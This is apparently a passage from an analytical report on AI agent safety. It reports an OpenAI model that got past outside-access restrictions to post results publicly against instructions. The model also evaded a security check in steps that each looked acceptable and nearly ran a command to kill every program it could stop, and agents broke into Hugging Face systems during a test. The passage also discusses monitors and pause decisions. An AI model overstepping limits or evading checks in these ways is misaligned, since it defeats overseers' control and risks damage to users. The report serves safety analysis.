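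These tests counted successful attacks, and the experiment with the testers counted refusals, but none measured how an attack affects users' trust. The experiments with corrupted AI advisers suggest that people may rely less on an agent after they notice an error, but a successful prompt injection may leave no visible sign. Anthropic could use the kind of data it already collects to check whether users turn off automatic approval after an attack becomes known, and how long they take to turn it back on.

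### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI withdrew an agent in 2026 and later brought it back under tighter limits. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the agent, a model that was trained to work alone for very long periods and had disproved a conjecture in geometry. A limited group inside the company was using it under monitoring when it began to behave in ways that pre-deployment tests had not revealed.

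OpenAI paused internal use of a model because of incidents in which it got around restrictions. In one case, the model had instructions to report its results only on an internal channel, but it spent an hour finding a way past restrictions on outside access and then posted the results on a public website. Earlier models had given up when they reached those restrictions. In another case, a security check blocked the model, and it got around the check in steps that each looked acceptable.

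The second case is a problem for any scheme for approving actions one at a time, including the table for the online shop, because a person or a program can approve every step and still get a result that nobody would have approved.

OpenAI therefore added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions. If it detects signs that the model is evading a limit, the monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. OpenAI also turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks, and made its actions easier for users to inspect. It restored limited access several weeks before publishing its account on 20 July.

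OpenAI doesn't describe this in terms of levels, but it fits the distinction between ability and permission. During the pause, the model was as capable as before, but OpenAI no longer let it do as much. After the pause, the monitor could stop a session that would previously have continued.

The evidence that the new safeguards work is thin. OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved and reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more" than before, without giving numbers. It judged everything they missed to be low-severity. One miss was a command that would have shut down every program the model had permission to stop on the machine it was using, but it timed out before it ran. Calling this low-severity seems generous, because only luck prevented the damage. OpenAI reports no serious evasion since the model's return, but that covers only a few weeks of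 limited use.

The pause still compares well with the restrictions on Patriot batteries after 2003, some of which remained in place fourteen years later. OpenAI used the failures to build tests it could run before bringing the model back, which gave it a basis for relaxing the restriction. It could also safely stop using the model for a while, whereas a crew under attack cannot safely shut down its missile battery.

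In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced further work on monitoring and containment, after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test. The work covers every stage of training, when an agent may already be taking actions but has no user to approve them.
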